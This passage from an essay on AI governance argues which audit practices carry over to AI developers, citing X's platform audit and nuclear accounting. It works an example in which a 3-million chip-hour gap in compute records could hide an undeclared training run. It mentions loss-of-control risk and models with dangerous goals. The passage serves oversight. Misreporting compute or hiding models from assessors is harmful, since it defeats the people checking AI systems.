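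The platform audits are in some ways the most worrying precedent, because when a law required professional auditors to judge something nobody had defined, they checked the paperwork. This supports Cotra, who fears that talk of auditing loss-of-control risk has got ahead of the science. FTI's audit of X is evidence on the other side, because FTI worked under the same vague law but still found that X had not properly assessed the effects of its recommendation system. FTI also applied standard readability tests to X's terms of service and published the benchmark. Auditors could therefore exercise judgement without settled standards, but the regime did little to reward them for it.

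The practices that transfer most easily from these regimes do not depend on measuring the risk itself. Even if nobody knows how to tell whether a model has dangerous goals, a developer can give an assessor a legal right to records, publish the contract, have each assessment cover the whole period since the last one, and punish employees who lie. Separate grades and outside inspection of the assessor would also work now. However, an assessor cannot yet give "reasonable assurance" that a developer will not lose control of its models, and one who offered it would be relying on the credibility of accounting without having comparable methods.

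Nuclear accounting could be adapted to track an AI developer's computing power, which is countable. It is harder to apply to model weights, because someone who copies them leaves the original untouched, while a thief who takes plutonium leaves less behind. The records that Brundage and colleagues say an auditor might request include those needed to compare the computing a developer declares with the computing in its logs. A developer with 100,000 chips, for example, has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its records of training, testing, customer use and idle time add up to 69 million, 3 million are unaccounted for. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, so a gap of about 4 percent could hide an entire training run of that size. An assessor could not tell from the gap whether the missing work was dangerous, but would have a precise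 reason to ask about a model that was not on the developer's list.
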